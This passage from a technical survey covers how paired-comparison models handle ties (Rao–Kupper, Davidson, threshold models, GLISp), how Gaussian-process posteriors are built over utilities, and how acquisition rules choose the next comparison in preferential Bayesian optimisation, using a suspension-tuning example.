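Splitting ties therefore has the same effect on the utilities as a Rao–Kupper model with a threshold δ close to zero. In that model, the probability of a tie is about 2δL(d)L(−d). The factor 2δ doesn't depend on d, so it doesn't affect the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to d, but it makes the probability of a tie approach zero as δ does. So splitting ties treats them as evidence that two options are close, but the fitted model can't predict a tie.

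The half-and-half version can also correspond to a model with many ties. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, showed that it gives the maximum-likelihood utilities when the three probabilities are

L(d)² for x, 2L(d)L(−d) for a tie and L(−d)² for y.

These are the probabilities for a judge who makes two independent forced choices and reports a tie if they disagree. The model is Davidson's with ν = 2, apart from the scale of d. It therefore predicts that equal options tie half the time, regardless of the data.

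About a quarter of English Premier League games end in a draw. Szczecinski and Djebbi predicted the second half of each of ten seasons and found that ν = 2 gave particularly poor probabilities. When they kept the ordinary Elo ratings but changed ν to 1 only for the predictions, the average score in every season was within 0.01 of that of a model that used ν = 1 throughout. So the ratings were adequate, and the poor predictions came mostly from the implied draw rate. Cattelan likewise found nearly the same utilities for the six universities whether ties were split or modelled with a threshold, but only the threshold model gave a probability of no preference.

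When ties are common, splitting them can also distort the size of the differences. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated the error when the judge follows the Rao–Kupper model but has to pick a winner at random in place of every tie, which has the same effect on average as splitting ties in half. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry estimate of d is

d + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d))/(1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d))].

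The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so the estimate is too close to zero. With ν = 2, a true difference of 2 is estimated as 1.83, and the error never exceeds 0.22. With ν = 3, where equal options tie half the time, the error can reach 0.51. The estimate still has the right sign for every pair, so the error matters mainly when the size of d is needed, for example to predict how often a driver would prefer one setting to another.

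### Estimating the tie parameter

When the tie parameter is fixed, a tie pulls the estimated utility difference towards zero. If the analyst instead estimates the parameter from the same answers, more ties also suggest that the judge declares ties more readily, which can cancel this pull.

Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, gives an example with two chess players who meet 72 times. The first wins 32 games, the second wins 8, and they draw 32. Davidson's model estimates ν = 2 and a strength ratio of 32/8 = 4, so d = log 4 ≈ 1.39. If we delete the draws, the estimate of ν falls to 0, but d is still 1.39. If we delete the draws but keep ν at 2, d rises to 2.77. Draws lower d directly, but they also raise ν, which raises d, and for an isolated pair the two effects cancel exactly.

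The statistician H. A. David objected to this property because many draws seem to be evidence that two players are close. Edwards points out that if a draw counts as half a win, a player with 48 wins and 24 losses has the same score as the first player in the example but gets a strength ratio of only 2. Edwards recommends estimating the strengths first, then the tie parameter with the strengths fixed, so that the overall tendency to draw does not affect the strengths.

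The Rao–Kupper model behaves differently. For the same 72 games, it estimates d = 0.93 with the draws and 1.39 without them, even though it also estimates the threshold. In general, for an isolated pair with w wins, l losses and t ties, the estimate is

d = ½[log(w/l) + log((w + t)/(l + t))].

Ties can therefore reduce the difference by at most half. When many pairs share one tie parameter, as they usually do, the cancellation in Davidson's model is no longer exact, and both models place two items closer together if they tie unusually often.

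A shared tie parameter is a strong assumption. In Cattelan's data, 22% of students had no preference between Milan and Barcelona, but only 8% had none between St. Gallen and Barcelona. The estimated utilities within each pair are nearly equal, so the fitted threshold model predicts 12% ties for both.

Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, examined 19,453 chess games between players whose ratings differed by at most 200 points. Draws became more common as the players' average rating rose, even when the difference between their ratings was the same. Glickman therefore lets the tendency to draw depend on the two players' average strength.

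Ameli and colleagues found that the standard Rao–Kupper and Davidson models fit ties between chatbots with errors of more than 10%. They reduced these errors by two orders of magnitude by giving each pair its own tie parameter, built from contributions by the two chatbots. Chatbot Arena had collected more than two million votes in its first year, enough to estimate many extra parameters. Two dozen answers from a driver are enough to estimate one at most, and fixing even that one in advance may be safer.

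### GLISp's losses as probabilities

In the probabilistic interpretation of GLISp that Bemporad and Piga propose, each answer has a probability proportional to exp(−c × loss), where c is the penalty per unit of slack. With c = σ = 1, the losses at d = 0 are 1 for each preference and 0 for a tie, so the probability of a tie is

1/(1 + 2e^(−1)) ≈ 0.58.

At d = 1, neither a tie nor a preference for x needs slack, so each has probability 0.47. At d = 2, the probabilities are 0.71 for x, 0.26 for a tie and 0.04 for y.

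The threshold, Rao–Kupper and Davidson models can estimate how readily the judge ties, but in GLISp the analyst fixes this by choosing c and σ. Equal options tie with probability 1/(1 + 2e^(−cσ)), which is more than one third for every positive margin. The model therefore can't represent judges like the Viennese students, who tied equal options with an estimated probability of 12%. This matters little if GLISp is only used to find the best setting, but its probabilities don't reliably predict how often a driver will report a tie.

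GLISp's weights are also maximum-likelihood estimates only in a restricted sense. Bemporad and Piga fix the overall size of the weights and maximise the likelihood over their direction. Their likelihood models both which pairs the judge compares and the answers, and it treats the comparisons as independent. Apart from a factor that does not depend on the weights, it makes pairs whose utilities differ by exactly σ the most likely to be compared. In practice, an algorithm chooses the pairs, partly based on earlier answers.

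Because of this detail, a tie at d = 0.5 does not pull the difference towards zero in GLISp. It would do so with a strength of 0.21 if we maximised the probability of the answers for the pairs actually compared.

### Ties inside and outside the band

The table shows how strongly one tie pulls towards zero in each method, with the tie parameter fixed. The settings are ν = 2 for Rao–Kupper, ν = 1 for Davidson and c = σ = 1 for GLISp.

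| d | Rao–Kupper | Davidson | Half win, half loss | GLISp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 1 |

In the three likelihood methods, a tie pulls the two estimated utilities together whenever they differ, and the pull grows smoothly with the difference. In GLISp, a tie pulls only when the difference is outside the band, and always at full strength. Chen and colleagues note that a tie pulls harder in the Rao–Kupper model than in the Davidson model.

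In the dial example, maximum likelihood alone would push the utilities of A and B apart without limit, because the driver preferred A to B and a larger difference always makes that answer more probable. A simple penalty, half the sum of the squared utilities, prevents this. With this penalty and ν = 2, the Rao–Kupper model gives A, B and C utilities of 0.45, −0.45 and 0 when the tie between B and C is left out. Including the tie changes them to 0.47, −0.36 and −0.11, so the gap between B and C shrinks from 0.45 to 0.25. The same tie had no effect in the simplified version of GLISp.

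Repeated ties make the difference larger. Suppose the driver compares B and C ten times and reports a tie each time. In the threshold model with √2 s = δ, the probability of one tie is 0.68 if the settings are equal and 0.48 if they differ by δ. If the driver's errors are independent, ten ties are about 36 times as probable under equality as under a difference of δ. GLISp's loss is zero in both cases when its margin equals δ, so the ten ties do not favour either case.

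The flat loss is still right for a judge with a wide band and little noise, because a tie then gives no information about where in the band the difference lies. The threshold model approaches this behaviour as s shrinks. With δ = 1 and d = 0.5, a tie's pull is 0.36 when √2 s = 1 and 0.09 when √2 s = 0.2.

The likelihood is therefore the better choice when the judge's answers to the same question vary, when the engineer plans to repeat questions, or when the goal is to predict the probability of each answer. A margin is better when the judge is consistent but can't notice small differences, or when a tie means only that the options are close enough for the purpose. However, a single mistaken tie outside the band has full pull in GLISp, and in the threshold model with normal noise its pull keeps growing with the difference in utility. In Davidson's model, the pull of a tie never exceeds ½,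 so this model is the safest of these methods when a driver may occasionally call two very different settings equivalent.

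## A Gaussian-process posterior over utilities

A GLISp surrogate and a maximum-likelihood fit each give a single utility function, with no measure of how uncertain it is, whether it was fitted to three answers or three hundred. A Gaussian process instead gives a probability distribution over the utility functions that could have produced the answers. An engineer can use this distribution to estimate how likely the driver is to prefer A to C or to call them equivalent, and how uncertain the utility is at the untested end of the dial.

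### From the prior to a prediction

Under the prior, with the dial's kernel and a lengthscale of 1, the utilities of A, B and C are jointly normal. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance is 0.61 between neighbours and 0.14 between A and C.

The likelihood is the probability of the driver's answers given the utilities, and any tie model from the previous section can supply it. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. If the driver had given numerical scores with normally distributed errors, the posterior would be normal, like the prior, and have a simple formula. Comparisons truncate or reweight the normal prior, so the posterior is no longer normal, and most of the methods below deal with this problem.

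Prediction for an untested option x needs no new data. Let K be the table of similarities between the tested options, k the list of their similarities to x, and u the list of their utilities. Given u, the utility of x is normal with

mean k′K⁻¹u and variance k(x, x) − k′K⁻¹k.

Averaging over the posterior of u gives the prediction. For an option far from all the tested ones, k is close to zero, so the prediction is close to the prior, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

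### Answers as inequalities

Suppose first that the judge follows Luce's threshold without noise. Each preference then gives one linear inequality in the utilities, and each tie gives two. The utilities that satisfy all these inequalities form a polytope, a region with flat sides. The likelihood is 1 inside the polytope and 0 outside, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the polytope and rescaled, which is a truncated normal distribution.

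The obvious way to sample from it is to draw utilities from the prior and discard those that contradict an answer. This quickly becomes hopeless. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining functions, 19 answers would leave about one draw in 500,000. Benavoli and Azzimonti therefore use linear elliptical slice sampling, which wastes no draws. It starts from utilities u that satisfy every answer and repeats four steps:

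1. Draw a second set of utilities v from the prior, ignoring the answers.
2. Form the ellipse of all combinations cos(θ)u + sin(θ)v.
3. Calculate the angles at which the ellipse crosses the sides of the polytope, and keep the parts inside.
4. Pick an angle at random from those parts, and use the utilities at that angle as the new u.

The squares of the sine and cosine sum to 1, so the combination has the same covariances as the prior. Step 3 only requires solving a simple equation for each inequality.

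If the answers contain a contradiction, the polytope is empty and no posterior exists. The noise-free model therefore suits only a perfectly consistent judge.

### The home-temperature example

A simulated example from Benavoli and Azzimonti shows what such a posterior can infer. A judge compared home temperatures but could not notice utility differences of up to 0.025. The judge gave 17 preferences and two ties, covering only a small part of the 120 possible pairs of whole-degree temperatures from 10 to 25.

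No comparison involved 18 degrees, so everything the model inferred about it came from the kernel. The preference between 13 and 18 degrees remained uncertain until the model had 40 answers, but the first 19 already gave a high probability that the judge would prefer 20 degrees to 18. With 40 answers, the preference for 20 over 18 became almost certain.

Benavoli and Azzimonti also ran a version in which the judge noticed every difference and so gave 19 preferences for the same pairs. That posterior, which they calculated from 60,000 samples, left even the order of 18 and 20 degrees uncertain. The lack of the two ties may explain this, but so may the weaker constraint from each preference. Without a band, a preference guarantees only that the preferred option has higher utility, whereas with a band it guarantees that the utility is higher by at least δ.

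### How much a tie tells

In the noise-free model, an answer with prior probability p rules out a fraction 1 − p of the prior, and so carries −log₂ p bits of information. Before the driver answers any questions, u(B) − u(C) has a standard deviation of 0.887. With a band of 1, the driver would tie B and C with probability 0.74, so a tie carries 0.4 bits. With a band of 0.1, the probability of a tie is 0.09, and a tie carries 3.5 bits. A preference for B carries less information with the narrower band, falling from 2.9 bits to 1.1.

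The distance between the settings matters too, because the prior expects neighbouring settings to have similar utilities:

| Distance between settings | Information in a tie, δ = 1 | Information in a tie, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 1 | 0.4 bits | 3.5 bits |
| Very large | 0.9 bits | 4.1 bits |

How much an answer of "equivalent" tells us depends on how small a difference the driver can notice. The missing comparison on the dial is between A and C. After the driver has preferred A to B, the posterior probability that the driver would also prefer A to C is 76% with the narrow band and 72% with the wide one. Adding the tie between B and C raises it to over 97% with the narrow band, but only to 75% with the wide one.

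Noise lowers the value further. Suppose the band is 0.1 and the noise in the perceived difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. A tie between B and C is still rare, with a probability of 0.08, but it now provides only about 0.5 bits of information about the utilities. A driver with such noisy impressions seldom reports a tie even between equally good settings, so the rarity of a tie is weak evidence about the settings.

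### The posterior mode as a kernel fit

The mode of the truncated posterior is the set of utilities with the highest prior density inside the polytope. The density of a normal prior decreases as u′K⁻¹u grows, so finding the mode means minimising u′K⁻¹u subject to the driver's answers. If we write the utilities as a weighted sum of bumps, u = Kβ, this quantity becomes β′Kβ, the kernel norm. The mode is therefore the kernel-norm surrogate with margin δ and no slack. On the dial with δ = 1, it gives A, B and C the utilities 0.50, −0.50 and −0.60, as before.

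The same link holds when the answers are noisy. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) combined a Gaussian-process prior with Thurstone's model. Their posterior mode minimises

½u′K⁻¹u − the sum of log Φ(z) over all the answers,

where z is the preferred option's lead divided by √2 s, the standard deviation of the noise in the perceived difference. The first term is the kernel norm again and the second is a loss. The problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the mode reliably. The solution again has the form Kβ.

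A kernel-norm margin method and a Gaussian process with the same kernel thus fit functions from the same family, but the margin method uses a hinge loss and the Gaussian process uses −log Φ. GLISp differs slightly more from the Gaussian process because it penalises the plain sum of squared weights instead of the kernel norm.

The larger difference is that the full posterior contains information that a method reporting only the mode loses. In the noise-free dial example with δ = 1, the mode puts A ahead of B by exactly 1, the smallest lead that the answer allows. Most of the posterior lies further inside the polytope, and the average lead is about 1.44. The tie between B and C does not move the mode, but it reduces the standard deviation of u(B) − u(C) from 0.88 to 0.53.

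The posterior also shows the uncertainty in the surrogate's odd prediction that position 5 is better than B. With the same band, the probabilities are about 43% that the driver would prefer position 5, 48% for a tie and 9% that the driver would prefer B. Position 5 is still more likely to be preferred than B, because B has lost a comparison and position 5 is untested.

### Noisy answers and the Laplace approximation

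When the model treats answers as noisy, every utility function keeps some probability, so the posterior remains defined even if answers contradict each other. Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation, which replaces this posterior with a normal distribution centred on its mode, with a covariance taken from the curvature of the log posterior there. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of options, not of comparisons, which helps when a judge compares the same few options many times. Most methods that search for the best option from comparisons still build on this model, according to *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026).

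The approximation fails when the posterior is lopsided. Comparisons make it lopsided because a preference for A almost rules out negative values of u(A) − u(B) but barely limits positive ones. The table shows the result on the dial after a precise driver (√2 s = 0.1) gives a single answer, preferring A to B. The last column is the probability that the driver would give the same answer again.

| Method | Mean of u(A) − u(B) | Standard deviation | Chance that B is better | Chance of the same answer |
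|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.70 | 0.54 | 3.6% | 95% |
| Laplace | 0.23 | 0.35 | 25.8% | 73% |
| Variational | 0.71 | 0.39 | 3.5% | 96% |
| Moment matching | 0.70 | 0.54 | 9.7% | 90% |

The Laplace approximation centres on a mode close to zero and extends symmetrically from there, so it gives B a one-in-four chance of being better. With ten times as much noise, its mean of 0.43 is close to the exact 0.47, and the standard deviations almost agree. The approximation is therefore least accurate for the most reliable judges. Benavoli and Azzimonti justify using the noisy model for consistent judges by proving that it approaches the noise-free model as the noise shrinks, but this result does not cover the Laplace approximation.

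*Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) found that the Laplace approximation was much worse than the exact posterior under the same prior and kernel settings, and that the exact posterior of the utility differences was heavily skewed. Expectation propagation, which fits a normal distribution by matching means and variances, usually does better than the Laplace approximation. In *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, Kuss and Rasmussen (2005) compared both methods with long sampling runs on the closely related problem of binary classification, and favoured expectation propagation.

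### Variational inference

Variational inference also uses a normal distribution, but adjusts its mean and covariance to fit the posterior as closely as possible. The measure of fit heavily penalises placing probability where the posterior has almost none. In the table, this penalty keeps the fitted distribution away from negative values, which leaves the mean nearly right but makes the standard deviation 27% too small. A search method that uses the standard deviation to decide where to look could therefore stop exploring too soon.

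The advantage is that the likelihood can take almost any form. Erarslan and colleagues use variational inference to fit their threshold model, including the width of the band. The three answers form ordered categories of the perceived difference, much like the rating categories that Chu and Ghahramani (2005) modelled in *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression*.

Variational inference can also handle the largest data sets, because it can summarise the function by its values at a limited number of points and process the answers in batches. Benavoli and Azzimonti trained such a model on 2.68 million comparisons derived from 50 people's film ratings, using 800 of these points. It predicted 90% of the test preferences correctly, against 71% for a standard recommendation method. Their model also used the viewers' age, sex and profession, and this extra data may explain part of its lead.

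### The exact posterior for noisy answers

With Thurstone's noise, the posterior is exactly a skew Gaussian process, a generalisation of the Gaussian process whose distributions can be asymmetric. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020) showed this in *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems*.

The method treats the differences that the judge perceives as unknowns alongside the utilities. Before the judge answers, the utilities and perceived differences follow a joint normal distribution. A preference for A over B means only that the perceived difference, u(A) − u(B) + noise, is positive. When some jointly normal variables are known to be positive, the variables correlated with them follow a skew normal distribution, so the posterior over utilities is skew normal. Each posterior sample is therefore the sum of two independent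 parts: an ordinary normal draw and a weighted combination of perceived differences drawn from a truncated normal distribution. Elliptical slice sampling draws these differences, and the engineer can reuse them for every new option.

Ties fit into the same scheme because a noisy tie confines the perceived difference to the range from −δ to δ, which is again a pair of linear inequalities. The method can also include numerical measurements with normally distributed errors, so an engineer who has ratings for some settings and comparisons for others can use both without further approximation.

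The drawback is that the truncated part has one dimension for each answer. The calculation needs a matrix with a row and a column for every comparison, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. This is trivial for a driver's two dozen laps, but comparing 50 paintings in all 1,225 pairs would require a 1,225-by-1,225 matrix, while the Laplace method needs only a 50-by-50 one. The results also contain sampling error. The posterior is exact for a given kernel, but Benavoli and Azzimonti still choose the lengthscale with a Laplace approximation, because the exact calculation involves a difficult integral with one dimension per answer.

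Even an exact posterior can be wrong if the model assumes the wrong noise structure. In one simulation, Benavoli and Azzimonti gave each temperature a single random disturbance that affected every comparison involving that temperature. When a model with independent noise in each comparison was fitted to 80 comparisons, it treated the disturbances as features of the utility, and its posterior was far too narrow. A model with one disturbance per temperature avoided both errors. The same choice of noise model arises in suspension tests. If the driver tries each setting once and compares from memory, a gust of wind during one lap affects all the comparisons with that setting. If the driver tries both settings again for every comparison, independent noise is a more reasonable assumption.

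### Updating after each answer

All these methods refit the posterior to the whole data set when a new answer arrives. Ryzhov's *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (October 2026) analyses a method that takes less computation and processes each answer only once. After each answer, it calculates the exact mean and covariance of the posterior, replaces this skewed posterior with a Gaussian process that has the same mean and covariance, and uses that process as the prior for the next answer.

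Suppose the judge prefers x to y. Let m be the current mean of u(x) − u(y), r the standard deviation of the perceived difference including noise, and c(w) the covariance between u(w) and u(x) − u(y). With φ as the standard normal density, the mean utility of every option w changes by

c(w)/r × φ(m/r)/Φ(m/r).

A surprising answer makes m/r negative and so causes a larger change. On the dial, the preference for A over B (with √2 s = 0.1) moves the means of A, B and C from zero to 0.35, −0.35 and −0.42. A similar formula reduces the covariances. Inference takes about as much computation as for an ordinary Gaussian process with numerical observations.

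After one answer, the mean and standard deviation are exact, as the table's last row shows, and only the shape of the distribution is wrong. From the second answer on, the method starts from a prior that is itself an approximation, so errors can build up and the result depends on the order of the answers. Ryzhov found that comparing distant options tends to increase these errors and comparing close ones limits them, and designed a rule for choosing pairs that keeps them limited.

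With that rule, the expected gap between the chosen option and the best one provably shrinks to zero. For one moderately smooth kernel, ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on this gap falls as n^(−1/4) with n comparisons and as n^(−3/8) with n noisy observations of the utilities themselves. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, or about 6 times as many direct observations. The proof assumes that judges always name a winner, but the update extends easily to ties because the mean and variance of a normal variable confined to an interval also have simple formulas.

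### What the data cannot set

Changing some parameters of these models does not affect the probability of any answer, so comparisons cannot determine them. The simplest is a constant added to every utility. Bıyık and colleagues remove it by changing the kernel so that the utility of one reference option is always zero. This changes the prior slightly, although they describe it as free of assumptions because any utility function can be shifted to equal zero at that option. On the dial, fixing u(B) = 0 in this way lowers the standard deviation of u(B) − u(C) from 0.887 to 0.795, which makes a tie a little more likely. Subtracting u(B) from the whole function would avoid this.

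The unit of utility is also arbitrary, as in the threshold model with noise, so the analyst must fix one of the model's scales: the prior spread of the utilities, the band δ or the noise s. Benavoli and Azzimonti set the spread to 1 in the noise-free model without ties, where it is the only scale. When they add a band, they fix δ at 1 and estimate the spread. In the noisy model without ties, they fix the noise.

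Erarslan and colleagues fix the spread as well as the noise. Fixing both is an assumption about how reliable the judge is, since the data could in principle determine the ratio of noise to spread. The assumption may still be sensible with few answers, because the ratio can then be almost impossible to estimate.

For example, take the band on the dial, with the spread fixed at 1 and no noise. The driver's two answers are most probable when δ is about 0.6, where their joint probability is 0.12. At δ = 0.1 it is 0.04. The two answers therefore favour the wider band by only three to one, even though it is six times as wide and the choice between the two widths largely determines how informative the tie is. It would be better to estimate δ from a separate test before the calibration begins, in which the driver compares settings a known number of clicks apart, several times each.

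## Choosing the next comparison

After modeling the driver's answers, the engineer chooses which setting to try next. Each answer takes at least one lap, so a poor choice wastes the driver's time. An acquisition rule uses the answers so far to score each candidate setting, or each pair of settings, and the engineer tests the candidate with the highest score.

### Why the surrogate's best setting is not enough

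The simplest rule is to test the setting with the highest fitted utility. Bemporad and Piga warn that this can easily miss the best setting. The dial example is an extreme case. Suppose the dial runs from 0 to 5. The GLISp surrogate fitted to the driver's two answers is highest at A, where it is 0.17, so the rule selects A again. Comparing A with itself adds no information, so the rule would keep selecting A, and the driver would never try position 4 even if it were far better.

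With more data, the failure is usually less obvious. The rule tests settings close to a good one, each answer improves the surrogate in that area, and the search settles on a local peak. A surrogate built from bumps that fade with distance gives settings far from any tested one a utility near zero, whether they are good or bad. A useful rule therefore has to combine exploitation (testing settings that already look good) with exploration (testing areas with little data).

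### The GLISp loop

GLISp adds an exploration term that depends only on the distances r₁, …, r_N from x to the N settings tried so far. In the form that Previtali and colleagues give, it is

z(x) = (2/π) × arctan(1/(1/r₁² + … + 1/r_N²)).

This term is zero at every setting tried and approaches 1 far away from all of them. GLISp tests the setting with the highest value of

u(x)/R + αz(x),

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest fitted utilities among the settings tried, and α ≥ 0 controls the amount of exploration. Comparisons do not fix the unit of u, and dividing by R makes it easier to choose α.

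The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Rescale each parameter to run from −1 to 1, and choose some initial settings that spread evenly over each parameter's range. The driver compares each one with the best so far.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the answers with the linear or quadratic programme, and occasionally recalibrate the width of the bumps.
3. Search for the setting with the highest score. This takes computing time but none of the driver's time.
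4. Ask the driver to compare that setting with the current best.
5. If the driver prefers the new setting, make it the current best. Add the answer to the data and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Testing N settings takes N − 1 comparisons. After rescaling, one position on the dial equals 0.4. With α = 2, the value used in Bemporad and Piga's benchmark tests, A scores 0.12 and position 5 scores 0.81, so the driver tries position 5 next. If α were below about 0.3, A would still have the higher score.

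A tie leaves the current best in place. If the driver follows Luce's threshold model, a setting that is better by less than δ ties with the current best, so the search can end with a setting whose utility is up to δ below the highest. Comparing both settings with a third might separate them, as with the cups of coffee, but GLISp only compares new settings with the current best.

Bemporad and Piga also propose a second rule, which picks the setting most likely to beat the current best according to GLISp's losses. This probability depends only on x's fitted lead over the current best and increases with that lead, so the rule always selects the surrogate's best setting, which is the procedure they warn against. They suggest adding z(x) to the probability if more exploration is needed. In their tests, the second rule did about as well as the first even without this term, probably because the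 initial settings, which used a third of the budget, had already explored the space.

### An exploration term that fades

Previtali and colleagues found that GLISp's exploration term becomes too small to matter. Each new setting adds a positive amount to the sum inside z, which lowers z everywhere. With five evenly spaced settings on one dial, z is at most about 0.02 between them, and with 25 it is at most about 0.0005. Multiplying z by α = 2 raises these limits to only 0.04 and 0.001, while the scaled surrogate varies by 1 over the settings tried. GLISp therefore ends up exploiting the surrogate almost exclusively, whether or not it has found the right region.

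Their extension, GLISp-r, rescales both terms to run from about 0 to 1. Because z is zero at every setting already tried, those settings cannot provide its scale. GLISp-r therefore groups them into clusters and also evaluates both terms at the midpoints between cluster centres, where z is likely to be large. The score is a weighted average of the rescaled terms. The weight on the surrogate starts at 0.95 and stays there while each new setting beats the current best. After a tie or a loss, it moves to the next value in the cycle 0.95, 0.7, 0.35, 0.

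C-GLISp, a later version by Zhu, Piga and Bemporad, handles the fading differently. Early in the search, its exploration term depends on the ratio between how crowded the settings are around x and how crowded they are around the current best. Both quantities grow as data accumulate, so the ratio need not shrink. The original term gradually replaces this one as the budget runs out.

Previtali and colleagues tested the three versions on nine standard functions with one to five parameters, running each function 100 times with a budget of 200 settings. They counted a run as solved if it closed more than 95% of the gap between the first setting and the optimum. The table gives the percentage of runs solved for each version, including a version of GLISp-r that only explores.

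| Test function | GLISp | C-GLISp | GLISp-r | Exploration only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 70.7 | 76.1 | 79.8 | 56.3 |
| Gramacy–Lee, 1 parameter | 31 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Bukin 6, 2 parameters | 99 | 60 | 78 | 16 |
| Rosenbrock, 5 parameters | 100 | 100 | 100 | 41 |
| Step 2, 5 parameters | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3 |

Most of GLISp-r's advantage comes from functions on which GLISp gets stuck at a local optimum, such as Gramacy–Lee. GLISp is better on Bukin 6, where exploitation works well. C-GLISp often needs more settings than the other two, with a median of 100 on Step 2 compared with 22 for the others. GLISp-r took 31% more computing time than GLISp, which hardly matters when each comparison requires a drive.

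GLISp-r also provably converges if the judge's preference meets Debreu's conditions and the cycle includes the weight 0, which means pure exploration. As the number of settings tried grows without limit, some of them come arbitrarily close to any given point. Because the utility is continuous, the best setting tried then approaches the best possible one.

The proof does not establish how quickly the method finds the best setting. It also applies to a cycle containing only the weight 0, which chooses settings without using the judge's answers and, as the table shows, rarely succeeds with five parameters. It does not cover a driver with an indifference band, whose ties are not transitive. For such a driver, dense sampling guarantees only that the final setting is within δ of the best.

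### Rules based on a posterior

Preferential Bayesian optimisation replaces the surrogate with a Gaussian-process posterior, which already indicates where the utility is uncertain. In 2007, Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh combined this posterior with expected improvement, the average amount by which a new setting exceeds the current best, with shortfalls counted as zero. If u(x) has posterior mean m and standard deviation s, and the current best has mean m*, the expected improvement is

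(m − m*)Φ(t) + sφ(t), where t = (m − m*)/s.

A high mean and a high uncertainty both increase it, so the rule needs no separate exploration term.

This formula comes from problems where the engineer can measure the utility of each setting. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) point out in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* that with comparisons, the uncertainty stays high even at settings already tried. Suppose a driver with a band of 1 and no noise has preferred A to B. The formula gives an expected improvement of 0.37 at A itself and 0.14 at position 5, so it ranks repeating A above trying position 5. Using the uncertainty of the difference u(x) − u(A) solves this problem, because the expected improvement is then zero at A and about 0.25 at position 5.

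González and colleagues took a different approach in 2017, based on duelling bandits, problems in which an algorithm learns only from the winners of pairwise contests. One of their rules draws a random preference function from the posterior and picks the option that would win most often against a random opponent. It then pairs that option with the one against which the result is most uncertain.

The expected utility of the best option, or EUBO, scores a pair by the average of the larger of its two utilities, E[max(u(x), u(y))]. Lin and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and Astudillo and colleagues extended it in 2023 to judges who pick the best of several options. If one option is fixed at the current best, EUBO equals that option's mean utility plus the expected improvement calculated from the difference between the two utilities. The corrected rule above is therefore a special case of EUBO.

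EUBO only considers the two options compared, although an answer can also change which third option looks best. The knowledge gradient takes this into account. It is the expected increase in the highest posterior mean after one more answer:

P(x ≻ y) × max E[u | x ≻ y] + P(y ≻ x) × max E[u | y ≻ x] − max E[u],

where each maximum is over all options. For years this seemed too hard to compute exactly, because an answer makes the posterior non-normal. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, showed that the mean after the answer still has a simple formula, the same one that Ryzhov's sequential method uses to update the mean. The result is exact only for the next answer, since the current posterior is still a normal approximation.

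The table compares the two rules before the driver has given any answers, with no noise and only A, B and C to choose from. The last column shows the knowledge gradient with an added term for ties, for a driver with a band of 1.

| Pair | EUBO | Knowledge gradient | Knowledge gradient, band of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| A and C | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

For A and B, the knowledge gradient is higher than EUBO because a preference for B would make C look even better than B. Noise lowers the knowledge gradient. If the noise in the perceived difference has a standard deviation of 1 and there is no band, the knowledge gradient for A and C drops to 0.42, while EUBO stays at 0.52. The band also lowers the value of both questions, by 47% for the neighbouring settings and 25% for the distant ones, because a tie here leaves all the means at zero.

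Wu and Gardner tested the exact knowledge gradient on six functions with two to seven parameters, using simulated judges who sometimes made mistakes. When mistakes were rare, it beat EUBO, random pairs and a form of expected improvement on all but one function. In a separate test on the Levy function with no mistakes, EUBO did slightly better, with a gap to the optimum of 0.0182 compared with 0.0191 for the knowledge gradient. The knowledge gradient was computed with a higher noise level than the true one, so it chose pairs that were further apart. None of these tests included ties, because the judges always named a winner.

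Max-value entropy search, which Wang and Jegelka introduced in 2017 for measured utilities, chooses the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about the highest utility. It scores each question by how much knowing the highest utility would reduce uncertainty about the answer, on average. A question with an unpredictable answer therefore scores zero if the answer would be just as unpredictable once the highest utility was known.

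### Bounds on regret

Regret is the utility of the best possible option minus that of the option chosen. Cumulative regret adds up this difference over all the options tested, including the bad ones. If cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of tests, the average regret per test shrinks to zero.

POP-BO (Xu and colleagues, 2024) has a bound on cumulative regret, which assumes that the kernel is known, the utility's norm is below a known limit, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. When Menn and colleagues wrote *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* earlier in 2026, they knew of no other preferential method with a regret guarantee. Ryzhov's later bound applies only to the option chosen at the end.

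Neither analysis allows ties. According to Erarslan and colleagues, POP-BO also needs direct measurements of the utility to choose some of its settings in practice. A suspension engineer has no such measurements. The bounds are therefore evidence that learning from comparisons can work in principle, but the engineer can't use them to work out how many laps to plan.

### GLISp against preferential Bayesian optimisation

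In 2019, Bemporad and Piga compared GLISp with the method of Brochu and colleagues on ten test functions. They ran each method 20 times per function, with the same number of initial settings and a simulated judge who never made mistakes. GLISp generally came closer to the optimum within the same number of comparisons. It also usually took less computing time, though the difference varied widely. GLISp took 68 seconds on the eight-parameter Rosenbrock function, compared with 306 for the other method, but on the six-parameter Hartmann function it took 58 seconds, compared with 61.

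The preprint's abstract calls GLISp "superior", but its introduction describes the results as similar and sometimes better. The abstract of the published version, *Global optimization based on active preference learning with radial basis functions* (2021), uses the word "competitive" and says that GLISp usually gets closer to the optimum. The later wording better fits a comparison with one older method on ten functions.

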